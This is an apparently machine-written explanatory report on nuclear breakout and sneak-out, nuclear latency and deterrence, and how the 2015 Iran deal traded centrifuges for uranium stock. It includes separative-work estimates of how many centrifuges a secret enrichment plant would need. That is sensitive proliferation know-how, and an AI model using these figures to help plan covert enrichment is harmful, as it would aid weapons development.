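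Outsiders found both plants before either had enriched uranium in quantity, but those discoveries don't rule out plants that nobody has found. Routine inspections exposed neither plant, since inspectors mainly check what a state declares. The Congressional Research Service reports that American and IAEA officials have expressed confidence that they could detect a secret effort, and that neither group has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment in Iran.

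Sneak-out would probably take longer than breakout. The Arms Control Association's 2014 paper ranks enriching at the known plants as the fastest route, diverting known uranium to a secret plant as the next fastest, and building a complete secret chain as the slowest. Levite and Dalton agree that secrecy presumably adds time but think it would be extremely difficult to estimate how much. A breakout at a known plant would begin in view of inspectors, while a sneak-out could be nearly finished before anyone knew it had begun, so an estimate that leaves it out understates the danger. The diversion route also becomes more attractive as the uranium stock is enriched further, since gas at 60 percent needs only about 2 percent of the total enrichment work. The risk of sneak-out is one reason the 2015 deal also placed centrifuge production under monitoring.

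In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014), a nuclear scientist at MIT, argues that the problem goes well beyond Iran and that developing countries working alone may already be able to build the basic centrifuge, a 1960s design. A blog post, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), quotes his description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. By the separative-work formula, such a plant would need roughly 1,500 IR-2m-class machines.

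Kemp calls detecting a secret programme "enormously difficult". His historical study found that current technology controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes, MIT News reported. He concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. His argument about detection is strongest for the plant itself. A secret programme also needs uranium, suppliers and trained people, any of which can reveal it, and Iran's two plants became known despite its efforts to hide them.

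### Will AI make secret sites easier to hide?

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others find out. AI might assist both, by replacing scarce expertise in designing centrifuge cascades or reactors and by picking out suspicious buildings in satellite images or suspicious orders in trade records.

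The model gives each side a score. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, reflecting a view that detectors now have a clear lead. The concealment score follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because commercial AI improves steadily whatever inspectors do. Detection rises in steps, by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. The gap between the scores sets the chance of catching a secret programme:

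gap = concealment score − detection score

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting a secret programme, or about 5 percent in total. In some runs this rate rises to as much as four times its starting level once concealment is far ahead. Other runs add a crash programme of detection, with larger upgrades in the first, third and sixth years. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years:

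| Initial doubling time of the concealment score | Usual upgrades | Usual upgrades, more states tempted | Crash programme | Crash programme, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 16% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 76% | 32% | 59% |

The percentages follow closely from the assumptions. The formula's chance of detection drops from 98 percent when concealment is ten points behind to about 12 percent when it is ten points ahead. Because the drop is so sharp, the result depends mainly on the date when concealment takes the lead. With a seven-month doubling time, that happens after about 13 months. The crash programme delays it by only about four months, so it barely changes the result unless more states are tempted.

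Allison and Herzog call their index a heuristic and not a forecast. Its weakest assumption is that a state's ability to hide a bomb programme could grow as fast as the abilities of AI models. Better advice from AI does not supply uranium or specialised metals, or disguise a building. They discuss the objection that states have often struggled to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, and reply that general-purpose AI spreads faster and already has skilled users. They also cap concealment to allow for physical limits, but the cap is about twice the level detection reaches under the usual upgrades, so concealment eventually overtakes detection in every version without a crash programme. The model does give a reason to improve detection before that happens.

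### Capacity and intent

A breakout estimate doesn't account for whether a government wants a bomb. The Arms Control Association made this its main criticism in 2020, observing that every country has a breakout time. Iran's had fallen from about a year to between three and six months since May 2019, yet a State Department report from 2020 found that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. Crisis Group had noted in 2015 that Iran had not tried to break out, even though its nominal breakout time had been under six months for four years. Japan has separated thousands of significant quantities of plutonium, so its breakout time is even shorter, close to zero if plutonium from power reactors is counted, but few governments treat it as an imminent nuclear power.

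Breakout time doesn't account for intent, so it can exaggerate the danger from a cautious government or understate the danger from a determined one. U.S. intelligence agencies tried to judge Iran's intent in their 2007 estimate. According to the CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a study of how the estimate was received, the agencies attributed Iran's 2003 halt in nuclear weapons work mainly to international pressure. They inferred that a "cost-benefit approach" guided Iran's decisions.

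Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, object to the importance that a significant quantity has acquired. President Obama had promised to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, while Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted to prevent it from gaining the capability to build one. In September 2012, Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon bomb at the United Nations. Israeli officials said the line stood for 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, one or two months from a significant quantity.

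Hymans and Gratias argue that the dispute depends on whether Iran would test a bomb before fielding one. If it would not, a significant quantity is the last stage that outsiders can reliably follow, and Netanyahu's line is prudent. If it would, Iran has no usable bomb until it tests. Hymans and Gratias expect Iran to test, because a deterrent has to be credible and because having the material does not guarantee a working weapon. American governments had assumed since the early 1990s that North Korea's plutonium meant it had one or two bombs, but its first test, in 2006, fizzled.

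They also argue from history. Of ten states that have had nuclear weapons, they count only Israel as almost certainly having fielded them without a test. Israel had French technical help, an American government willing to keep quiet and no nuclear-armed rival in its region, and Iran had no equivalent advantages. The count is open to dispute because they accept circumstantial evidence that South Africa tested secretly in 1979, and they date Pakistan's arsenal to after its 1998 tests, although most accounts date it to 1990.

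A test is good evidence that a state has a bomb, but it comes too late for a government that wants to prevent the first one. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, described the problem with waiting by asking, "how do you tell that they have not assembled?" Breakout time at least refers to a stage when other governments can still act.

FPRI doubted that extra time to act was worth much. It argued that the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb the enrichment plants, and that a government already making a dash was unlikely to negotiate an end to it. Iran might be more reluctant to start if it knew that an attack would be the only possible response. FPRI also thought the official figure was based on the wrong plant. Natanz was vulnerable to bombing, so a government expecting an attack would enrich uranium at Fordow, which was slower but protected by a mountain.

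Crisis Group, which favoured a deal, also saw "little practical difference" between breakout times of six, twelve and 24 months, since air strikes could follow within days. But it wanted close monitoring and broader engagement with Iran, while FPRI wanted Iran's excess centrifuges dismantled. FPRI's view of diplomacy is hard to reconcile with the American judgment that pressure had worked in 2003, although halting a long research programme is easier than stopping a dash already under way.

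### The case for a limited measure

Defenders of breakout time do not claim that it measures everything. The State Department official who called it a useful metric also described it to the Congressional Research Service as a framework for negotiating "technical measures related to enrichment". Levite and Dalton regard it as a "partial and imprecise indication" but say it became the usual measure because fissile material is a bottleneck on the way to a bomb and is easier to observe and count than the rest of the work. The IAEA's authority also centres on nuclear material, and no international body has a formal mandate to assess warhead design or delivery systems.

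A treaty can limit the amount of nuclear material and the number of centrifuges, and inspectors can check both. Limits on material also restrict some of what the estimate leaves out, because a warhead design is useless without a core and a second bomb needs as much material as the first. These limits do little against secret sites, which need separate monitoring.

The Institute for Science and International Security publishes a threat score that combines breakout time with hostile actions, hostile rhetoric, transparency, sensitive nuclear capabilities and weaponisation work. One edition gave Iran 157 points out of 180, up from 151 in February 2024. Iran's short breakout time accounted for 30 of the 157. Such a score covers more of the danger than breakout time alone, but it would be hard to negotiate because diplomats could hardly agree a ceiling on rhetoric and inspectors could not verify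 one.

The reply is less persuasive when politicians use breakout time as the test of a whole policy. Gary Samore, formerly President Obama's arms control coordinator, said the administration needed a one-year figure "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, compares the preference for such tangible indicators with Cold War debates that focused on the balance of forces and neglected Soviet goals. The Arms Control Association still wanted to keep the limits on breakout, but asked governments to pair them with talks on regional security and investment in Iran's economy, in the hope of giving Iran less reason to want a bomb.

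## What is nuclear latency, and what does it do for a state that has it?

A government that stops short of building a nuclear bomb may still hope to gain from being close to one. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that whether it had to do so "depends least of all on Yugoslavia." By 1966 the country had reactors and a small plant near Belgrade for separating plutonium. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, treats the warning as an example of a common strategy. Political scientists disagree about whether the strategy works, and for a long time they also disagreed about which states could try it.

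### Which states are latent?

Some definitions of latency are very broad. *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (Pilat, 2014) defines it as having many or all of the technologies, facilities, materials, expertise and other resources needed for a bomb, short of full weaponisation. This is a fair description, but it can't be used to count latent states.

Sagan (2010) argued in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* that loose definitions led officials and scholars to exaggerate how many countries could build a bomb quickly. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to make nuclear weapons, which would be dangerous if they also had fissile material. Greenpeace reported this as 35 to 40 countries that could build atomic weapons "in several months."

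Scholars had made a similar mistake with more elaborate methods. In 1984 Stephen Meyer published a list of latent states based on ten indicators of industrial capacity, such as steel, nitric acid and electricity production. He could not measure expertise directly, so he took three years of running a research reactor as a sign that a state had nuclear engineers, and factories making cars, radios and televisions as a sign that it had specialists in explosives and electronics. Richard Stoll later updated the list but assumed that any state could buy uranium.

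In 2007 Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke revised the indicators again. In their data for 2001, Trinidad and Tobago was closer to a bomb than North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and would test a weapon in 2006. Egypt, with two research reactors, ranked above South Africa, which had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and still held at least 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

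These rankings affected a policy argument. Jo and Gartzke concluded that enthusiasm for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five member states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, was "misplaced" because the technology had spread anyway. Sagan replied that the indicators missed the main obstacle, getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium. He also distinguished latency, meaning how quickly a state could make a weapon from its current position, from self-sufficiency, meaning how far it could make one without outside help. Steel and nitric acid are better indicators of self-sufficiency than of latency, and no nuclear-armed state has been fully self-sufficient.

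Following Sagan's advice, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted plants instead in *Almost nuclear*. They treated a state as latent if it had at least one plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium. They started with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, assuming that no other country was likely to have such a plant, and searched trade journals, IAEA records and other open sources for plants in each. They included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and ruled a country out only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued the technology. They found 241 plants, built in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Another release of the data, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, lists 253.

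The estimates compare as follows. The first comes from *Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 study led by Albert Wohlstetter.

| Who counted | What made a state latent | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Wohlstetter's team, 1977 | Access to fissile material, without nuclear weapons | 9 |
| Meyer, for 1982 | Ten industrial indicators, including uranium deposits | 34 |
| Stoll, for 1992 | Similar indicators, with uranium assumed to be available | 48 |
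| Fuhrmann and Tkach, 1939 to 2012 | An enrichment or reprocessing plant at any time | 31, including 10 that built nuclear weapons |

The plant count is the most useful of these measures because it depends on the equipment that makes fissile material, but it is still crude. About 40 percent of the plants were laboratories, and Yugoslavia, which could separate only small amounts of plutonium, counts as latent just as Japan does with its commercial plants. The dataset may also omit plants that are still secret.

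### How far is a latent state from a bomb?

Estimates of how long a state would need to build a bomb vary widely, and knowing which nuclear plants it has is not enough to determine the time. Wohlstetter's team estimated that the nine states that already had fissile material would need one year, fifteen others with only a reactor and its spent fuel would need four, and all other states would need at least six. The fifteen included Iran and Israel, though most observers now think Israel had assembled its first bomb by 1967.

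A 2006 study by Robert Harney and colleagues listed 196 tasks between uranium ore concentrate and a first batch of six weapons, and estimated that a crash programme would take five years. A 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used the historical record instead of American engineering experience. Of 18 countries that had taken an interest in centrifuges, only seven had produced more than tiny quantities of enriched uranium, and those seven had taken 14 years on average to produce a significant amount. Iran took 21 years to reach a large-scale plant, by Fuhrmann's count.

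Sagan concluded that any general measure of latency was probably a "chimera," because states at the same technical level work with different urgency and competence and may want different weapons. Outsiders often said Japan could have a bomb in six months to a year. After a North Korean nuclear test, an internal Japanese government study reportedly put the time at three to five years, because it assumed Japan would build a breeder reactor, expand its reprocessing plant and develop a warhead small enough for a missile.

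### By-product or hedge?

A state that enriches uranium for power stations acquires some latency even if it doesn't intend to. The Netherlands runs a commercial enrichment plant and has shown no serious interest in a bomb. Other states acquire latency deliberately, a strategy called hedging, which Ariel Levite examined in a 2002 study that Fuhrmann and Tkach cite. According to Fuhrmann, a hedging state prepares in case its security worsens, and it usually wants its adversaries to know how close it is to a bomb.

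The same plant can serve either purpose, so outsiders have to infer the government's intentions from other evidence. *Nuclear Latency and Hedging* (2019) criticises researchers for neglecting how a programme can look like a bid for weapons when it is not. Fuel security is one current motive that could be misread this way. Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of its enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore institute, reports that countries are therefore considering building their own enrichment plants. A government may also be undecided, or divided, about what it wants. Itty Abraham, a historian of nuclear programmes whom Sagan cites, calls this "nuclear ambivalence."

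Governments have tolerated Japan's plutonium but punished Iran for its centrifuges, which shows how much the surrounding evidence matters. Japan belongs to the NPT, lets the IAEA inspect its plants and has no known weapons programme. Fuhrmann lists it as a hedger, but he and Tkach had said only that it "may have" wanted to keep the option open. Iran also belongs to the NPT, but its secret plants, the evidence of past warhead research and its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent all count against it.

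Japan's alliance with the United States might explain the difference just as well, but being an ally did not protect South Korea from American pressure when it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s. The American ambassador wrote that Washington had to make clear that its whole security and political relationship with Seoul was at stake. The plant was for civilian use, but South Korea also had a weapons programme in that period, which suggests that conduct matters even among allies.

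### How could an unbuilt bomb deter anyone?

Deterrence usually means threatening an attacker with punishment. A state without a bomb cannot retaliate with one immediately, but Fuhrmann identifies three threats that it can still make:

| Mechanism | The threat | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | "If you do this, we will build a bomb" | In 1961 Egypt's President Nasser said Egypt would get atomic weapons if Israel built them | Useless if others think the state will build one anyway |
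| Deterrence by delayed attack | "If you start a war, we will build a bomb and use it" | Japan, which US defence intelligence said in 1999 could build a crude device within a year | The war may end before the bomb is ready |
| Deterrence by doubt | "We may already have one" | Iraq in 1991, whose possible bomb worried American commanders | May provoke an attack while the state is still unarmed |

Breakout time matters most for deterrence by delayed attack. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and no latent state today could build a bomb that quickly. Iraq began a crash programme after invading Kuwait in August 1990 and hoped to have a weapon by April 1991, but the American-led coalition liberated Kuwait in February. The coalition's commanders worried that Iraq might have a bomb but attacked anyway, so the case shows that such doubt can cause anxiety,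 but not that it deters. When the 2015 deal was reached, Iran was thought to need about a year to build a bomb, so a threat to build one in wartime would mainly have worried an enemy expecting a long occupation.

Delay also weakens a threat only to build a bomb, not to use it. A leader who provokes another country into arming may have left office by the time it does. The late Sir Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, thought it unwise to rely on leaders looking that far ahead. A state that carries out the threat may also face sanctions and lose allies, and once it has built a bomb it can no longer threaten to build one.

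Fuhrmann argues that latency can still deter under three conditions. First, the state needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant that its adversaries know about, because the plant shortens the time needed to build a bomb and shows that the state is serious. In the early 1980s Belgium might have built a bomb as quickly as Argentina, but only Argentina had an active programme to make fissile material, and only Argentina worried other governments. Second, the issue must be important enough to justify building a bomb. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, nobody expected Japan to build one in response. Third, a state that threatens to build a bomb if provoked must convince others that it will not build one otherwise. Fuhrmann calls this restraint. Its drawback is that a state that convinces everyone it is unarmed can no longer deter them by leaving them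 unsure whether it has a bomb.

### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann and Tkach used their dataset to test whether latency protects a state from military threats. For every ordered pair of states in each year from 1945 to 2000, they checked whether one had started a militarised dispute with the other, which could be anything from a threat or show of force to war. With other factors held at their averages, a latent state was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target than a state without latency. This result held when they accounted for active weapons programmes. Latent states also seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but that link disappeared after the same adjustment. Fuhrmann and Tkach described their findings as preliminary and did not claim that latency had caused the difference.

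Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They too defined latency by enrichment and reprocessing plants, but they examined a range of military and bargaining outcomes. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", which fits earlier research suggesting that it attracts sanctions and preventive strikes. They expected Iran's remaining capacity under the 2015 deal to do its economy and security more harm than good. On this view, critics were too worried that the deal would increase Iran's influence. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) later considered the possible benefits and harms of latency for international politics, and stressed how little anyone knew about it.

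Fuhrmann argues that such results conflict because earlier studies asked whether latency works in general, without separating the conditions in which it should work from those in which it should not. For example, the standard list of militarised disputes includes the 2006 airspace incident. Such minor cases provide little evidence for or against a theory that expects latency to deter only serious threats.

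In *Influence without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) examined how four outcomes changed when states became latent: fatal military disputes, international crises, how closely other countries' foreign policies matched the state's own, and deployments of American troops. He also studied twenty cases for evidence of what leaders believed. In a summary for the book blog Page 99 Test (2024), he reports that after states became latent, they had fewer crises and better relations with adversaries, those adversaries were less likely to build nuclear weapons, and American commitments to latent allies were stronger. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), an account of a talk he gave, says that restrained programmes tend to bring these benefits, while states actively pursuing a bomb often meet entrenched opposition. Fuhrmann's theory predicts that even the benefits of restraint "may be small and inconsistently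 obtained".

*Atomic Ambiguity* suggests that some of the American support for latent states may come from Washington's uncertainty about what those states intend. If so, latency brings influence partly by making other governments nervous.

None of these studies can fully separate the effect of latency from the reasons states acquire it. States that can afford an enrichment plant tend to be richer and better connected, which may also protect them. Looking at when a state becomes latent helps, but governments also choose when to build, often because their security has changed.

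The 2015 test has two further weaknesses. It counts a state as latent whenever it has a working plant, but 21 of the 31 countries built at least one plant in secret, and a plant cannot deter adversaries who do not know about it. Its many observations also come from few countries. Japan is paired with every potential challenger, year after year, but it is still only one latent state. The test's statistical correction accounts for repeated observations of the same pair of states, but not for the same state appearing in many pairs.

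It is hard to tell whether latency deters attack, because successful deterrence leaves little evidence. Historians can look for records of leaders who held back from war because of a neighbour's centrifuges, but often there are none. Statements by the latent state's leaders are weaker evidence, since those leaders have an interest in claiming that the strategy works.

### Does latency invite attack?

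Thomas Schelling warned in 1962 that a country might start a preventive war if it feared that its opponent would rush to rearm. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that latent states would race to build weapons before their rivals did. History gives these fears some support. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

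Fuhrmann argues that the danger of attack is greatest early on. Once a state has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, it probably has many other sites, and an attacker cannot be sure of knowing about all of them. Centrifuges can be moved, scientists can rebuild, and bombing a working plant may spread radioactive material. He writes that by then it "may be too late" to attack with acceptable consequences. He uses Iran as an example, but allows that a military as strong as America's might be able to destroy several dispersed sites.

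In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's working enrichment plants. The attacks count against the idea that reaching this stage makes a state safe. They are weaker evidence about Fuhrmann's distinction between restrained and unrestrained programmes, because Iran was hard to classify. It was still a member of the NPT and had no confirmed bomb programme, but it was stockpiling uranium enriched to 60 percent. Calling Iran's programme unrestrained because it was attacked would make the theory impossible to disprove. A fair test would classify each programme using only what was known before any attack.

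### Threats and promises

Besides deterring an attack, a state may use latency to seek aid, security guarantees or sanctions relief in return for not building a bomb. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that this works best in a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, develops the argument through studies of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. He finds that some states have won concessions from superpowers this way, but many others have failed.

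Volpe argues that the state has to make others believe both its threat to build the bomb and its promise to stop if it gets what it wants. As its capacity grows, the threat becomes easier to believe and the promise harder. A country with only a research reactor can be ignored because its bomb is years away. If a country can already make weapons-grade uranium and turn it into a warhead, the other side may assume that it will build the bomb regardless, or that it will accept concessions and then start again. Volpe places the limits of the sweet spot around the ability to produce fissile material.

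This conflicts with Fuhrmann's prediction that states gain more influence as they get closer to a bomb, partly because Fuhrmann is mainly concerned with deterrence, where a state only has to keep things as they are, while Volpe is concerned with extracting something new. They also disagree about whether an advanced state can make a believable promise of restraint. Fuhrmann thinks it can, by keeping to the NPT and avoiding work that only makes sense for a weapon. According to Fuhrmann, Volpe accepts that a non-proliferation agreement can show restraint, but thinks that a believable one demands too much of a state that has already produced fissile material.

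The 2015 deal offers some support to both. Iran obtained sanctions relief even though it could already enrich uranium to nearly 20 percent, so its latency had not made a credible promise impossible. But to be believed, it had to remove most of its installed centrifuges, give up most of its enriched uranium and accept close inspection. These limits also lengthened its breakout time, which made the promise easier to trust because Iran could no longer break it quickly.

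## How did negotiators build the 2015 Iran deal around one year?

The talks behind the 2015 deal began in secret. In March 2013 American officials led by William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, and Jake Sullivan, an adviser to Vice President Biden, met Iranian officials in Oman. Hassan Rouhani, who had promised engagement over the nuclear programme, won Iran's presidential election that June. By the autumn his foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, was negotiating openly with Secretary of State Kerry and the other powers. Iran then had about 19,500 centrifuges, just over seven tonnes of low-enriched uranium gas and 196 kilograms of gas enriched to nearly 20 percent. *Uranium*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the deal, puts Iran's breakout time at that point at one to two months.

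### The interim deal

Iran's breakout time was so short mainly because of the 196 kilograms. By the separative-work formula, this gas contained just enough uranium for one significant quantity. The roughly 10,000 centrifuges Iran was running could have finished enriching it in about three weeks, not counting time for set-up or breakdowns. Starting from the low-enriched gas, the same machines would have needed about two and a half months.

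Iran and the six powers agreed to an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, in Geneva on 24 November 2013. For six months Iran would stop enriching above 5 percent, and it would dilute its gas enriched to near 20 percent or convert it to oxide, a solid that centrifuges cannot use. It would install no more centrifuges and would allow IAEA inspectors into Natanz and Fordow every day. In return it would get about $7 billion in sanctions relief. Kerry (2013), in *Secretary Kerry Remarks in Geneva*, said this first step "widens the length of time possible for breakout."

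Albright told the Senate that removing the near-20 percent gas would set Iran back many months in reaching a threshold he considered destabilising, even if the deal lapsed after six months. He also warned that Iran could reverse every step, and he called the expected gain in breakout time "woefully inadequate for the long term." The parties extended the interim deal twice while they negotiated a permanent one. By 2015 all the near-20 percent gas was gone, which was one reason breakout estimates were longer that year.

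The interim deal also let negotiators avoid arguing over whether Iran had a right to enrich uranium. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had called that right a red line, while American officials denied that any country had it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, a final deal "would involve a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits", so Iran would keep some enrichment, and the two sides could negotiate how much. Breakout time gave the Americans a way to decide what amount they could accept.

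### Why twelve months?

In April 2014, Robert Menendez, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, pressed Kerry on a Wall Street Journal report that the powers might aim for a breakout time of six to twelve months, and that officials no longer thought they could get Iran to dismantle its enrichment plants. Kerry replied that six to twelve months would be "significantly more" than the two months Iran then needed, but he did not commit to accepting that range. Iran Watch's *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2014) reprints the exchange.

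Pawlak and Hafezi (2014), in *U.S. Warns of Iran's Two-Month Nuclear "Breakout" Capability*, reported that the powers wanted to stretch breakout time to "perhaps as much as a year." A former coordinator at the US National Nuclear Security Administration later said in Defense One that American negotiators had instructions to seek a deal that extended it to one year and kept it there for a decade or more.

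Neither Kerry's testimony nor the Defense One article explains why the figure was twelve months, but the hearing shows why the length of breakout time mattered. Menendez argued that every set of sanctions had taken at least six months to become enforceable, and longer to have much effect. If he was right, Iran could complete a six-month breakout before new sanctions began to hurt, and the president would have to choose between war and a nuclear-armed Iran. Kerry answered that sanctions would not make the difference once Iran was openly racing for a bomb, and that the United States would probably respond "immediately."

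A government that responded immediately would not need a full year. The extra months matter more to one that wants to confirm what is happening, consult its allies and try pressure first, in line with the purpose Jon Wolfsthal gave for the one-year goal. The Arms Control Association describes the powers' realistic aim as making breakout harder and less attractive for Iran, since they could not make it impossible. That aim favours a longer breakout time but not any particular length.

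The cost to Iran helps to explain why the target was not longer. The formula gives the number of IR-1s that Iran could run for each target, assuming it kept 300 kilograms of low-enriched gas and each machine delivered 0.9 SWU a year:

| Target | IR-1s Iran could run | Share of the roughly 9,900 it was running |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9,800 | Nearly all |
| 12 months | 4,900 | Half |
| 24 months | 2,500 | A quarter |

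A six-month breakout time would have let Iran keep almost every centrifuge it was using if it gave up most of its uranium and put its idle machines into storage. A two-year breakout time would have required it to shut down three-quarters of the centrifuges in use. One year required a large cut but left Iran with a working plant. Kerry told Menendez that the administration would strive for "the longest period we can get", which suggests that negotiators chose twelve months at least as much because of what Iran would accept as because of any calculation of how long a response would take.

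### Trading centrifuges for uranium

Defense One compares the inputs to breakout time to sliders. If Iran keeps more uranium, it has to run fewer centrifuges for the breakout time to stay the same. The same formula shows how many IR-1s would fit a one-year breakout time at different sizes of stock:

| Stock of 3.67 percent gas | IR-1s for a one-year breakout time |
|---|---|
| None | 6,000 |
| 300 kg | 4,900 |
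| 600 kg | 3,900 |
| 1,000 kg | 2,500 |
| 7,154 kg, Iran's stock in November 2013 | 2,100 or fewer |

Up to about 1,100 kilograms, each extra 100 kilograms of gas reduces the number of centrifuges Iran can keep by about 350. Beyond that, Iran would already have enough gas for one bomb, so a larger stock makes much less difference. If Iran had insisted on keeping all its uranium, the Americans could have accepted only about 2,100 IR-1 centrifuges. By giving up nearly all of it, Iran could keep more than twice as many.

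Both governments could defend the exchange at home. Crisis Group noted in March 2015 that centrifuge numbers attracted disproportionate attention in Congress, although they were only one of several inputs. Iran could say that thousands of its centrifuges were still enriching uranium, and American officials could point to a stock that had almost disappeared. The smaller stock was also a more durable gain for the Americans than the table shows, because Iran could reinstall a stored centrifuge but would need about five years at the permitted capacity to replace seven tonnes of gas.

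This bargain did not cover plutonium, and the negotiators dealt with Iran's unfinished reactor at Arak separately.

### Iran's plans for a larger programme

Iran wanted to enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and a one-year breakout time ruled that out. At 0.9 SWU a year each, 5,060 IR-1s can make a little under one tonne of 3.67 percent uranium a year. A large power reactor needs roughly 20 tonnes a year, which would take more than 100,000 IR-1s. A plant that size could make one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium in about three weeks, so limiting Iran's stock of enriched uranium could not have kept the breakout time at one year.

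The negotiators postponed Iran's larger enrichment programme. In the preface to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran looks forward to a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards a commercial enrichment programme. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could make up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, at first without rotors, the spinning tubes that enrich the uranium. After the tenth year it could make complete machines. Iran would also give the IAEA a long-term enrichment plan. The plan remained confidential, but according to the Belfer Center's guide, American officials knew its substance and Congress received it.

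In the meantime Iran could rely on imported fuel. Fuel assemblies from Russia for Russian-built reactors did not count towards the 300-kilogram limit, and the powers offered to help Iran acquire modern reactors with an assured fuel supply. This addressed Iran's need for electricity, but Iran also wanted to produce its own fuel, and for that it would have to wait until the limits expired.

### The limits

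Negotiators agreed the main terms in Lausanne on 2 April 2015. In a joint statement, Zarif and Federica Mogherini, the EU's foreign policy chief, promised limits on Iran's enrichment capacity, enrichment level and stockpile for specified periods. The United States and Iran then published separate summaries, and Khamenei and other Iranian leaders disputed the American one. Zarif said nobody yet had any obligations beyond those in the interim deal. The American summary already contained the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and the 5,060 working centrifuges that appeared in the final deal, concluded in Vienna on 14 July.

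Most of the limits ran from Implementation Day, when sanctions relief began:

| Subject | What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | No more than 5,060 IR-1s enriching uranium, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock | No more than 300 kg of UF6 at up to 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material; up to 1,044 IR-1s stay, idle or making stable isotopes for uses such as medicine | 15 years |
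| Research on advanced machines | Tests with uranium only on the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 years |
| Arak reactor | A new design of at most 20 megawatts; all spent fuel leaves Iran | The reactor's lifetime for the spent fuel |
| Other heavy-water reactors | None | 15 years |
| Reprocessing | None, except to make medical and industrial isotopes | 15 years |
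| Uranium and plutonium metal | No production or research | 15 years, with possible exceptions for research-reactor fuel after 10 |
| Work on a nuclear explosive | No computer simulation of a device, and no multi-point detonators without approval for another use | No end date |

The deal repurposed Fordow and Arak instead of closing them. Menendez had complained in 2014 that officials first promised to dismantle Arak and then spoke of finding it another purpose. Under the design attached to the deal, the rebuilt Arak reactor's core would contain about 850 grams of plutonium-239 at the end of each 250-day cycle, or about 1.1 kilograms of plutonium in total. Iran would need seven or eight cycles, about five years, to produce the 8 kilograms in a significant quantity. It would also have to keep the spent fuel, which the deal required it to ship abroad within a year of removing it from the reactor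 or as soon as it was safe to move.

Several less prominent clauses protected the one-year estimate. A cap on the number of centrifuges controls a plant's capacity only if the machines do not improve, so Iran and the IAEA had to agree on a way to measure their performance. According to the Belfer Center's guide, a significant improvement in the IR-1 would count as exceeding the cap. The 5,060 machines also had to stay in their existing cascades, which were poorly arranged for making weapons-grade uranium. Iran could replace a broken IR-1 only after inspectors confirmed the failure, and only with one from storage. It could make new ones only when the number in storage fell to 500.

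The clauses on near-20 percent uranium covered the material that Albright thought Iran might recover. Iran had to make the remaining oxide into fuel plates for its research reactor in Tehran, send it abroad or dilute it. For 15 years Iran could not build or operate a plant to turn the plates or scrap back into gas. If Iran could not buy fuel for the reactor, the powers would supply near-20 percent oxide in batches of about 5 kilograms, sending each new batch only after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had used the previous one.

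### Watching for a secret plant

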